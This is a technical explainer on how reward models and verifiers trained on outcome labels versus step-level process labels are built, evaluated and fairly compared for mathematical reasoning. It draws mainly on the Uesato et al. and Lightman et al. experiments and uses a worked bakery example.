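# How to compare reward models and verifiers trained on different supervision

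## Learned evaluators and the labels they are trained on

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps and ends with an answer. Wrong solutions often read as smoothly as right ones, so researchers train a second model to judge the solutions. They call this second model a reward model or a verifier, more or less interchangeably. Here, *evaluator* means either one, and *generator* means the model that writes the solutions.

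Learned evaluators are trained on labeled solutions. An outcome label marks a whole solution, usually by whether its final answer is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on these labels to give each solution a single score. A process label marks one step as correct or incorrect. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step and is usually trained on process labels, which may come from people, repeated sampling or another language model.

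Researchers disagree about how much the finer labels help. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) found similar final-answer error rates under process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found process supervision clearly better on harder competition problems. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested four evaluators across fourteen subject areas, and the strongest overall was trained on outcome labels.

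### What evaluators are for

The simplest use of a learned evaluator is to choose among samples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a verifier on it. For each test problem, they drew 100 solutions from the generator and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved on fine-tuning the generator alone by about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

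An evaluator that can score unfinished solutions can also guide a search. The generator proposes several next steps, the evaluator scores them, and only the better branches continue. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that use beam search and tree search. Guiding the generator this way does not always improve accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues picked the best candidate after every step instead of waiting for the full solution, final-answer error rose by 1–2%.

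Evaluators also supply the reward when the generator is trained with reinforcement learning, which shifts its parameters towards outputs that score well. An ORM can give only one reward, at the end of the solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead gave a reward after each step, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. When an ORM supplied the reward, accuracy reached 81.8%.

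### One solution and its training records

This invented problem illustrates the kinds of label. A bakery makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, throws away 10 burnt ones and packs the rest in bags of 8. It sells every bag for 3 pounds and pays 5 pounds for its stall. How much money is left? The reference answer is 25. Suppose the generator writes a five-step solution with an error in step 3, where 80 ÷ 8 should be 10.

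| Step | Generator's text | ORM label | PRM label, up to the first error | Value-model target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90 rolls | | 1 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 90 − 10 = 80 rolls left | | 1 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 80 ÷ 8 = 12 bags | | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 12 × 3 = 36 pounds | | none | 0/8 |
| 5 | 36 − 5 = 31 pounds; the answer is 31 | 0, for the whole solution | none | 0 |

The ORM's record consists of the problem, the full solution and a single label of 0, which a script can assign by comparing 31 with 25. The record doesn't show which two steps are good and which one is bad. Lightman and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, because the model must determine where the solution failed in order to generalise well.

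The PRM's record has the labels 1, 1, 0 and stops at the first error, because later steps can be hard to label. Step 4 correctly calculates 12 × 3 = 36, for example, but there were never 12 bags. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the correctness of such steps is open to dispute. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error to keep the comparison between the two kinds of label simple. Both then show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the process labels add only its location. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled each step by whether the steps *so far* are correct, which would make the record 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

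A value model predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in the correct answer. To build its targets, a researcher cuts the solution after each step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach 25. The fractions in the table are made up, but the pattern is realistic. After step 3, one completion in eight redoes the division correctly and reaches 25. Wang and colleagues use the same counts to label steps for a PRM, which is called Monte Carlo labelling. Their soft label is the fraction itself. Their hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so step 3 would be labelled as good, which is one of the method's known faults.

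A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict, so its training examples are text. The input is the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify it. The target might be "Steps 1 and 2 are right. In step 3, 80 ÷ 8 is 10, not 12. Is the answer correct? No." Target formats vary. For example, *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one model to output only a Yes or No on the final answer, another to give a verdict for each step, and a third to write a rationale before each of those verdicts.

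Outcome and process labels can also contradict each other. If the generator had made a second mistake and written 12 × 3 = 30 in step 4, the last line would have been 30 − 5 = 25. The ORM's label would then be 1, while the PRM's labels would still be 1, 1, 0. Such lucky solutions, which have a correct final answer but at least one wrong step, are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. Among solutions with correct final answers, expert annotators working for Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection.

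### The losses, and what each score estimates

ORMs and PRMs are usually discriminative evaluators, meaning that they output a score directly, and both usually train on binary cross-entropy. Write $x$ for a problem with its full solution, $y$ for the outcome label and $f(x)$ for the ORM's score, a number between 0 and 1. The loss on one solution is

$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log f(x) + (1-y)\log(1-f(x))\,\big].$$

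For the PRM, let $x_{1:t}$ be the problem with the first $t$ steps, $z_t$ the label of step $t$ and $g(x_{1:t})$ its score. In the form that Lee and colleagues give,

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\big[\,z_t \log g(x_{1:t}) + (1-z_t)\log(1-g(x_{1:t}))\,\big],$$

where $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. Training averages either loss over the dataset. (Readers who consult *Math-Shepherd* will find both losses without the leading minus sign; as printed, minimising them would push every score the wrong way.)

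Suppose an ORM scores the bakery solution at 0.70 early in training. Its loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20, and the correction applies to the whole solution. A PRM that scores the first three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 has per-step losses of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.36. About 85% of that loss comes from step 3, so most of the correction applies to the faulty division.

Over a large dataset, binary cross-entropy is lowest when the score for each kind of input equals the fraction of those inputs labeled 1, so the score estimates the probability of the event that the label records. An ORM estimates the probability that the final answer matches the reference. A PRM estimates the probability that the current step is correct, or that all steps so far are correct under the definition in Uesato et al. A value model estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly, which depends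 on both the steps already written and the skill of the model that finishes it. A correct first step in a very hard problem should get a PRM score near 1 but may have a value near 0.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) stresses the difference between judging a step and forecasting an outcome, and adds that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is in essence learning to be a value model.

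The distinction between an ORM and a value model is also not firm. By default, Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict the outcome label after every token, and they note that the result is a token-level value function. In the bakery example, the target would be 0 even after the correct "6 × 15 = 90". But other sampled solutions begin with the same line and end correctly, so the best prediction at that point is the share of all solutions with that beginning that succeed. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM in the same way and then used only its score at the final token. The same model is therefore an ORM when researchers use only its final score and a value model when they use its scores at earlier tokens. Cobbe and colleagues also found that the token-by-token verifier learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but eventually performed better and overfitted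 less.

Generative verifiers are trained with the standard language-modelling loss, which raises the probability of each next word in the target text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Because the verifier may write a different rationale on each run, the paper averages this probability over 32 sampled rationales. When the verdict concerns the final answer, the score estimates the same probability as an ORM's score. But most of the words the model learns to predict are in the rationale rather than the verdict, so the quality of the written checking matters, whereas an ORM writes no rationale.

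Some evaluators learn from pairwise preferences. The label then records only which of two solutions, or two steps, is better. If $u$ is the preferred one and $v$ the other, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(f(u)-f(v)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In this case $f$ can be any real number. Let $u$ be a correct solution to the bakery problem and $v$ the faulty one. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.20, and so do scores of 102.0 and 100.5. Only the difference counts. Such an evaluator can rank several solutions to one problem, but its score does not amount to a probability of being correct, and anyone who wants a verdict from it has to fit a cut-off separately.

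### What each kind of supervision requires

The table lists what a researcher needs to produce the labels, besides problems and sampled solutions. "Human labour" means labelling or writing done specifically for the evaluator, and excludes writing reference answers.

| Evaluator and source of its labels | Reference answers | Step boundaries | Human labour | Sampled completions | Stronger judge model | Written rationales |
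|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, check of the final answer | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| PRM, human labels | Optional, as an aid to annotators | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, several per step | No | No |
| PRM, labels from a judge model | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| PRM, Monte Carlo and judge labels that agree | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, several per step | Yes | No |
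| Value model | Yes | Only for values at step ends | No | Yes, or one outcome per sampled solution | No | No |
| Generative verifier, one verdict | Usually | No | Optional, to write rationales | No | Usually, to write rationales | Usually |
| Generative verifier, a verdict per step | As for the source of its step labels | Yes | As for the source of its step labels | As for the source of its step labels | Usually, to write rationales | Usually |
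| Evaluator trained on pairwise preferences | Only if correctness decides the pair | Only if the pairs are steps | Only if people choose | No | Only if a model chooses | No |

Human labels are expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues collected and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues also collected human process labels, but they showed their annotators a reference solution.

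Monte Carlo labelling uses computation instead of paid human annotators. Wang and colleagues ran eight completions from each step, so the bakery solution would need 32 for its first four steps alone. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Judge labelling needs no reference answer, only a model good enough to check each step. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, as the judge. They also tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo counts place the first error in the same step. This filter kept about 40% of their data.

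Many pipelines divide text into steps at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that some generators put blank lines between fragments of a single thought, while others put several inferences in one paragraph, so a step in one dataset may be only part of a step in another. They replaced all the line breaks with spaces and then had a language model insert new ones between logical steps.

An obvious way to produce written rationales is to ask a language model to check a solution and keep the text if its verdict matches the label. Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that many of the rationales kept this way were poor, since a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. They got better rationales by showing the model that writes them a reference solution, which they removed before training the verifier. The rationales in *GenPRM* (2025) also include code that checks the step.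 A verifier can be trained without rationales. The simplest one that Zhang and colleagues describe learns to answer only Yes or No, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also trains a generative reward model without rationales.

### Two measures of an evaluator

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems solved when the evaluator picks one of N sampled solutions. For test problem $m$ the generator writes solutions $x_m^{(1)},\dots,x_m^{(N)}$, the evaluator selects the one with the highest score, and a script compares its final answer with the reference. With $M$ problems, $a_m$ for the reference answer and $\hat a(x)$ for the answer that solution $x$ gives,

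$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a(x_m^{(i^*)}) = a_m\big],\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i f(x_m^{(i)}).$$

A process reward model needs a rule for combining its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if each score is an accurate probability that its step is correct given the steps before it. Wang and colleagues use the lowest score.

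A best-of-N score is hard to interpret without a baseline and a ceiling. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most frequent of the N answers and needs no evaluator. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct. With eight samples per problem, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba report a majority-vote accuracy of 66.2% and a ceiling of 74.7%, averaged over seven benchmarks. Their PRM trained on PRM800K reached 64.9%, which is 1.3 points below majority voting.

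First-error F1 tests whether an evaluator can find mistakes. Its home is ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. On a flawed solution the evaluator succeeds only if it names exactly that step; for the bakery solution, step 3 earns credit and step 4 earns none. On a sound solution it succeeds if it reports no error. First-error F1 is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

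$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{flawed}}\,A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{flawed}}+A_{\text{sound}}}.$$

The same PRM, tested on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, located the first error in 53.1% of flawed solutions (110 of 207) and passed 95.3% of sound ones (184 of 193). The harmonic mean of the two rates is 68.2. This is lower than the overall accuracy of 73.5% across all 400 solutions because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate. An evaluator that never reported an error would pass every sound solution but have a harmonic mean of 0, because it would miss every flawed one.

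A PRM outputs a score for each step, not the location of the error, so the test also needs a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. The half-trained PRM from the bakery example gave step 3 a score of 0.60, so it would miss the mistake at that threshold but catch it at 0.7. First-error F1 does not apply to an ORM that returns a single score, unless someone derives step scores from it in another way. Lee and colleagues also report an F1 on ProcessBench, but theirs grades a verdict on the whole solution, so it is not comparable with a first-error F1 on the same data.

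### Why a gap between two scores is hard to read

When one evaluator scores higher than another on one of these measures, its labels may not be the reason, because people who change the labels nearly always change something else too. In their main experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem. They trained the PRM on a dataset about a tenth the size, which they deliberately filled with convincing wrong solutions, so only 14.2% of its solutions reached the correct answer. They acknowledge that the two training sets are not comparable, and they ran smaller experiments to isolate the effect of the labels.

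Newer comparisons often change the form of the evaluator as well as its training labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a generative PRM fine-tuned on as few as 8,000 process labels beats discriminative PRMs trained on far more. This result is for the whole method, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the selected labels, the rationales or the additional computation used to write them.

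Even the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues reported has this problem. Final-answer error was 14.8% when an ORM selected among their fine-tuned generator's samples and 14.1% when a PRM did. The ORM was trained on 96 samples per problem. The PRM's human labels covered only 1,560 solutions, all to problems that the generator's majority vote had got wrong. Because this set was so small, Uesato and colleagues initialized the PRM with the trained ORM's parameters, so the PRM also benefited from all of the ORM's outcome supervision.

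## Deciding which question the comparison answers

The PRM's head start in the comparison by Uesato and colleagues is a flaw if the goal is to learn whether step labels are better than outcome labels, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the better of the two models.

### Three questions

Comparisons of evaluators usually address one of three questions. The deployment question is which finished evaluator works best for a particular job. The budget question is which kind of supervision produces the better evaluator for a given cost. The detail question is whether more detailed labels produce a better evaluator when everything else stays the same.

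If the question is which evaluator to deploy, only the test conditions have to match. All the evaluators should judge the same candidate solutions, with a similar amount of computation per solution. Their backbones and training data can differ. Each evaluator can use its own aggregation rule or threshold, as long as its developers chose it on problems outside the test set.

A comparison made with one generator may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM from Mistral-7B and used each to select from 256 solutions per problem on 500 MATH problems. With the original generator, the PRM reached 37.3% accuracy, the ORM 36.4% and majority voting 35.1%. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, the PRM reached 41.1%, the ORM 41.3% and majority voting 42.3%. The ORM's new lead over the PRM amounts to about one problem in 500, but both now scored below majority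 voting, which needs no evaluator. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluators were too weak for the improved generator.

The answer may also change with how a team uses the scores. When Uesato and colleagues used step-by-step selection, final-answer error rose by about 1% with the PRM and 3% with the ORM, which suggests using a PRM for step-by-step search. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) argue for the opposite choice, because a model trained on outcome labels acts as a value model. A best-of-N test on complete solutions can't settle this disagreement.

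For the budget question, the total cost, the backbone and the tests have to match, but the amount of data should differ because labels differ in price. Suppose, with invented prices, that 3,000 pounds pays either for step labels on 1,000 solutions or for sampling a million solutions and checking their final answers with a script. The fair comparison is between a PRM trained on the 1,000 and an ORM trained on the million. Cutting the ORM's data to 1,000 would remove the main advantage of outcome labels, which is that they are cheap. Each side can also select its examples as it likes, provided that the cost of selecting them comes out of the same budget. That budget should also include labels that are later discarded. Uesato and colleagues screened 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21, then removed the work of four of those, losing 21% of their labelled training data.

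To isolate the effect of label detail, the evaluators must use the same solutions, label source, backbone, starting parameters and training procedure, and differ only in whether they are trained on one label per step or one per solution. When a script can supply the outcome labels but people must supply the step labels, the step labels cost more for the same solutions. One experiment therefore can't usually show both whether more detailed labels help and which kind of label is the better use of a fixed budget.

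This design can easily introduce a second difference between the models. *ScalePRM* compares three generative reward models, all trained with the same labelling method, as sources of reward for reinforcement learning. The model that writes a rationale before each step verdict does best, but it differs from the outcome-only model in two ways, since it gives more verdicts and writes out its reasoning. The model that gives step verdicts without rationales is the fairer match for the outcome-only model.

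An evaluator trained on both step labels and outcome labels also needs to be compared with baselines trained on both. If the baselines receive only one kind, the evaluator might win because of the additional supervision and not the new method. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains on a random 20% of PRM800K together with outcome labels, using three outcome-labelled examples for each step-labelled one. It therefore includes baselines that receive both kinds of label, one of which is an existing method with an outcome objective added.

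### Adding step labels to an outcome model

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and divided GSM8K into 7,118 training, 256 validation and 1,319 test problems. For the main comparison of evaluators, they fine-tuned the generator on the dataset's human-written solutions.

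The ORM had 96 samples per training problem, or roughly 680,000 solutions. For the PRM, annotators looked at three solutions to each selected problem and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that gives incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. After cleaning, the PRM data had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The PRM's learning rate was twenty times lower than the ORM's.

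At test time, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem from the generator. They added up the evaluator's scores for all solutions with the same final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that gave it. With the fine-tuned generator, this weighted vote reduced final-answer error by about one point compared with plain best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring solution overall.

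Majority voting gave a final-answer error of 22.3%, the ORM 14.8% and the PRM 14.1%. The gap between the ORM and the PRM is about nine of the 1,319 problems. Uesato and colleagues also measured reasoning error, the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found a wrong step. This was 11.4% with majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM.

Each of these reasoning-error rates comes from 200 solutions, so the evaluators differ by about two solutions. The raters also disagreed. The ORM's rate is 0.6% if a mistake counts only when both raters see it, and 8.3% if one rater is enough. The same two ways of counting give 0.5% and 6.5% for the PRM. The data support a large improvement over majority voting in final-answer error, and probably in reasoning error, but they don't show that one evaluator is better than the other.

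The ORM did slightly better in other tests in the paper. Uesato and colleagues applied the same models, without further training, to 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH. Final-answer error was 65.4% with the ORM, 67.7% with the PRM and 67.6% with majority voting. When they used the evaluators to train the generator as well as to choose among its solutions, final-answer error was 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM. The training procedures also differed, because the PRM version chose the best candidate at every step while the ORM version chose among full solutions.

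The near-tie may be partly because the ORM had already learned much of what it could have learned from process labels. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with both kinds of label on 913 steps from 162 validation solutions. The predictions agreed with the process labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of this difference follows from how the labels work. An ORM that gives a high score to a correct early step in a failed solution agrees with the process label and disagrees with the outcome label. But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The ORM's score therefore seems to depend on whether the reasoning is sound as well as whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues suspect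 that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a correct answer.

The paper's headline conclusion, that process and outcome supervision give similar final-answer error, rests mainly on a different comparison. For systems with reward models, it reports an error of 16.6% with a generator trained by reinforcement learning on final answers and 14.8% with one fine-tuned on human-written solutions. An ORM chose among the samples in both cases, so these figures compare ways to supervise a generator, not an evaluator.

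On the deployment question, the ORM and PRM nearly tie on GSM8K. The results answer only part of the budget question. Adding 1,560 annotated solutions to an ORM with roughly 680,000 automatically labelled ones changed little, but a full answer would need another model with the same extra spending used in a different way. The results don't answer the detail question, because the two models differ in training history, amount of data and choice of problems.

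### Two best efforts on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to build the best evaluator they could from each kind of label. They trained the base version of GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then built both evaluators and the generator from it. They trained the PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions cover about 12,000 problems. These include 4,500 problems from the original MATH test set, so they tested their models only on the remaining 500. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and shared no solutions with PRM800K.

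The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each evaluator chose the one it scored highest. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, a difference of 29 of the 500 problems. Majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM was ahead at every number of candidates, and its lead grew with the number. A larger pool has more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that the evaluator might score highly, and the PRM handled this better than the ORM did.

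Lightman and colleagues also tested the models on questions from outside MATH, taken from recent AP and AMC exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question. AP exams are university-level tests for American school students, and the AMC is a school mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
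| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The total is 224 in the paper's text, but the rows add up to 234. The PRM leads on every exam. The ORM is behind majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall advantage over voting comes entirely from the AMC. The exams are short, so the 17.8-point gap between the PRM and the ORM on calculus is only eight questions.

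The PRM's 5.8-point lead is strong evidence for choosing it over the ORM if the choice is between these two finished models for similar problems, but it is weaker evidence about the labels. Lightman and colleagues called the training sets not directly comparable because of two differences. The ORM's larger dataset should help the ORM, and the convincing wrong solutions in the PRM's dataset should help the PRM. If size had been the only difference, the result would have been stronger evidence for step labels, because the PRM would have won despite having less data. With both differences present, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the labels.

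The labels also differ in their errors, since some of the ORM's positive labels went to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues leave open whether to blame outcome supervision for these errors. The answer doesn't affect the deployment question, because the ORM performs the same either way. It matters a great deal for the detail question, because outcome labels from a careful human judge would be just as coarse but wouldn't contain these errors.

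Lightman and colleagues rejected the seemingly obvious remedy of training the ORM on PRM800K because so few of the solutions in that dataset reach the correct answer. They tried mixing the PRM800K solutions with randomly drawn ones, but this did not improve the ORM. The detail question therefore remains unanswered at this scale. The budget question does too, because the evaluators did not have to keep to a common budget.

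### Why the two papers disagree

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Uesato et al. to the amount of supervision. They say a small amount of process supervision can perform about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision performs better when researchers collect more of it. But the two experiments differ in many other ways.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, large scale |
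|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH |
| Backbone | 70-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | 75,000 |
| Size of ORM dataset relative to PRM dataset | More than 400 times | About 10 times |
| PRM's starting point | The trained ORM | The GPT-4 base model, trained further on mathematical text |
| Choice of solutions for step labels | Random samples, for problems that majority voting got wrong | Mostly convincing wrong solutions |
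| Selection at test time | Weighted vote over 96 solutions | Highest score among 1,860 solutions |
| PRM's lead in final-answer accuracy | 0.7 points | 5.8 points |

The amount of supervision is a plausible explanation, since Lightman and colleagues had 48 times as many solutions with step labels. The amount relative to the ORM's data probably matters more than the absolute amount. When Wang and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM on about 10,000 examples each, the PRM was about 4 points ahead. Step labels can therefore help on a small dataset if the ORM's dataset is just as small.

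The explanation is incomplete because the PRM in the DeepMind experiment started from the trained ORM. The near-tie therefore shows only that a short period of additional training on 1,560 annotated solutions, at a low learning rate, changed the ORM very little. It doesn't show that those solutions are as useful as 680,000 automatically labelled ones, and a PRM trained on them from scratch might have done much worse.

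Task difficulty is the main alternative. Wang and colleagues used the same labelling method on GSM8K and MATH and found that the PRM's lead over the ORM was larger on MATH. The lead was 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH for solutions from LLaMA2-70B, 0.9 and 2.3 for LLemma-34B, and 0.7 and 1.7 for DeepSeek-67B. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ORM does well on GSM8K because the problems need fewer steps.

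These figures don't isolate difficulty, though, because the backbone changed with the task. Wang and colleagues trained the GSM8K evaluators from LLaMA2-70B and the MATH evaluators from LLemma-34B. Their Mistral-7B experiment used the same backbone for both tasks, and the PRM's lead with the original generator was 0.9 points on each. This experiment covers only one small model, but it is the closest to a controlled test, and it doesn't support the difficulty explanation.

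The claim that step labels help more on hard problems depends partly on measuring the gain in percentage points. On GSM8K the ORM leaves few errors to correct, so even a much better evaluator can gain only a few points. In the tests with the three larger generators, the PRM removed 9% to 17% of the ORM's errors on GSM8K but only 3% to 7% on MATH, so by this measure its advantage was larger on the easier task. The MATH percentages may understate the PRM's advantage, since no evaluator can pick a correct answer when all 256 candidates are wrong.

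The gap between the two original papers' results doesn't depend on this choice. Uesato and colleagues' PRM removed about 5% of the ORM's errors, while Lightman and colleagues' removed about 21%. Lightman and colleagues also found the PRM ahead at every difficulty level within MATH, so the hardest problems are not the whole explanation.

Difficulty may still have an indirect effect through false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They are rare on GSM8K, so grading a whole solution there by its final answer gives nearly the same result as checking its steps. Lightman and colleagues say that MATH arguably overemphasises false positives, the main weakness of final-answer checks. This would hurt an ORM more on MATH than on GSM8K, even with equal amounts of data.

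Step-level feedback can help even on easy problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model scored 33.1% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, 63.7% after training with rewards for individual steps, and 53.8% after training with rewards only for final answers. This experiment compares rewards for training a generator, so it is only loosely relevant to choosing among finished solutions. But it suggests that the room for improvement on GSM8K depends on how strong the generator is.

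The backbone is a less convincing explanation. Lightman and colleagues' smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation than GPT-4, also did better with process supervision, although the large PRM supplied their labels. Wang and colleagues found that the PRM beat the ORM on GSM8K with backbones of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The PRM can evidently beat the ORM without a backbone as strong as GPT-4, but a stronger backbone could still widen its lead.

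The choice of examples probably contributed to the difference, but it can't easily explain all of it. Uesato and colleagues selected hard problems and drew solutions at random, whereas Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions that would fool their current PRM. In small-scale tests, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful. That gain is substantial but much smaller than the 48-fold difference in the number of annotated solutions.

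The remaining differences in procedure would all tend to shrink the gap that Uesato and colleagues measured. Their PRM started as a copy of the ORM, so the two were likely to make many of the same mistakes. Their weighted vote also gave both evaluators the benefit of majority voting, which can hide differences in their scores. Uesato and colleagues used only 96 candidates, and the PRM's lead in the OpenAI experiment grew with the number of candidates. The number of candidates can't explain much on its own, though, since Lightman and colleagues still found a 9.1-point lead on the outside exams with 100.

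The amount of process supervision is therefore the most likely main cause, and the shared starting point is nearly as likely. Testing this would require annotating 75,000 GSM8K solutions, or training a PRM on MATH from a finished ORM and 1,560 annotated solutions, and neither paper includes such an experiment. The two results are compatible either way, because one concerns a small addition to an existing ORM and the other compares two evaluators that their developers built separately and made as strong as they could.

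### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Design | What must match | What may differ | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: which finished evaluator works best for this job? | Let every evaluator judge the same candidates, from the generator that the team will use | Problems, candidates, use of the scores, computation at test time | Backbone, labels, training data, aggregation rule | Large-scale comparison by Lightman and colleagues |
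| Budget: which supervision gives the better evaluator for a given cost? | Give each annotation pipeline the same budget, and repeat at several budgets | Total cost, backbone, tests | Amount of data, selection of examples, source of labels | Uesato and colleagues, but only for the value of adding step labels to an ORM |
| Detail: do more detailed labels help when all else is equal? | Take one set of solutions and one source of labels, and train on step labels in one case and whole-solution labels in the other | Solutions, source of labels, backbone, starting parameters, training procedure, tests | Only the detail of the labels | Small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues |

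## Changing only how detailed the labels are

Testing the effect of label detail requires two sets of labels that differ only in how finely they describe a solution. This is hard to do when people mark the steps and a script checks the final answers, because the two sources disagree about some solutions. If the process reward model (PRM), which is trained on the step labels, then performs better, the cause could be the finer labels or the disagreements. Taking both kinds of label from one source removes this ambiguity.

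### One labeller for both evaluators

The procedure has five stages:

1. Sample one set of solutions from one generator.
2. Have one labeller, either a person or a model, read each solution and mark its steps up to the first wrong one.
3. Use these marks as the process labels.
4. Derive the outcome label from the same marks. It is 1 if the labeller passed every step and 0 otherwise.
5. Train one evaluator on the process labels and another on the outcome labels, starting from the same backbone, and test both on the same candidate solutions.

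If $z_t$ is 1 when the labeller passes step $t$ and 0 when the labeller fails it, the outcome label for a solution of $T$ steps is

$$y = z_1 \times z_2 \times \cdots \times z_T.$$

The bakery solution that ends in 31 and its lucky version that ends in 25 both have the marks 1, 1, 0, so both get an outcome label of 0.

The fifth stage also requires decisions about the loss, the other training settings and the amount of data. Yu and colleagues trained their outcome and process models with the same squared-error loss, so a difference in loss could not explain any difference in results. Other settings are harder to match. A PRM has several targets per solution and an ORM may have only one, so a learning rate that suits the first may not suit the second. Tuning both models with equal effort on held-out problems is therefore fairer than giving them identical settings. It also helps to repeat the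 comparison at several dataset sizes. *ToolComp* (2025) does this for solutions that call software tools, using 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its training data.

### Three sets of labels on the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues used this design in the small-scale part of their study. A small generator wrote the solutions, and the datasets ranged from one to 200 solutions per problem. Human labels for so many solutions would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM from their main experiment to label them and trained much smaller evaluators on those labels.

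Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it a probability above 20% of being wrong or unreasonable, which is what a negative label means. They call the threshold arbitrary, but they set it low because the large PRM slightly favoured positive labels. The process labels ended at the first wrong step, as they had for the human annotators, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step passed. They also trained a third series of evaluators on the same solutions, with outcome labels from a final-answer check.

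If the labeller catches the faulty division, the bakery solutions would get these labels:

| Training labels | Source | Solution ending in 31 | Lucky solution ending in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Large PRM | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Outcome, derived from the step marks | Large PRM | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome, from the final answer | Script | 0 | 1 |

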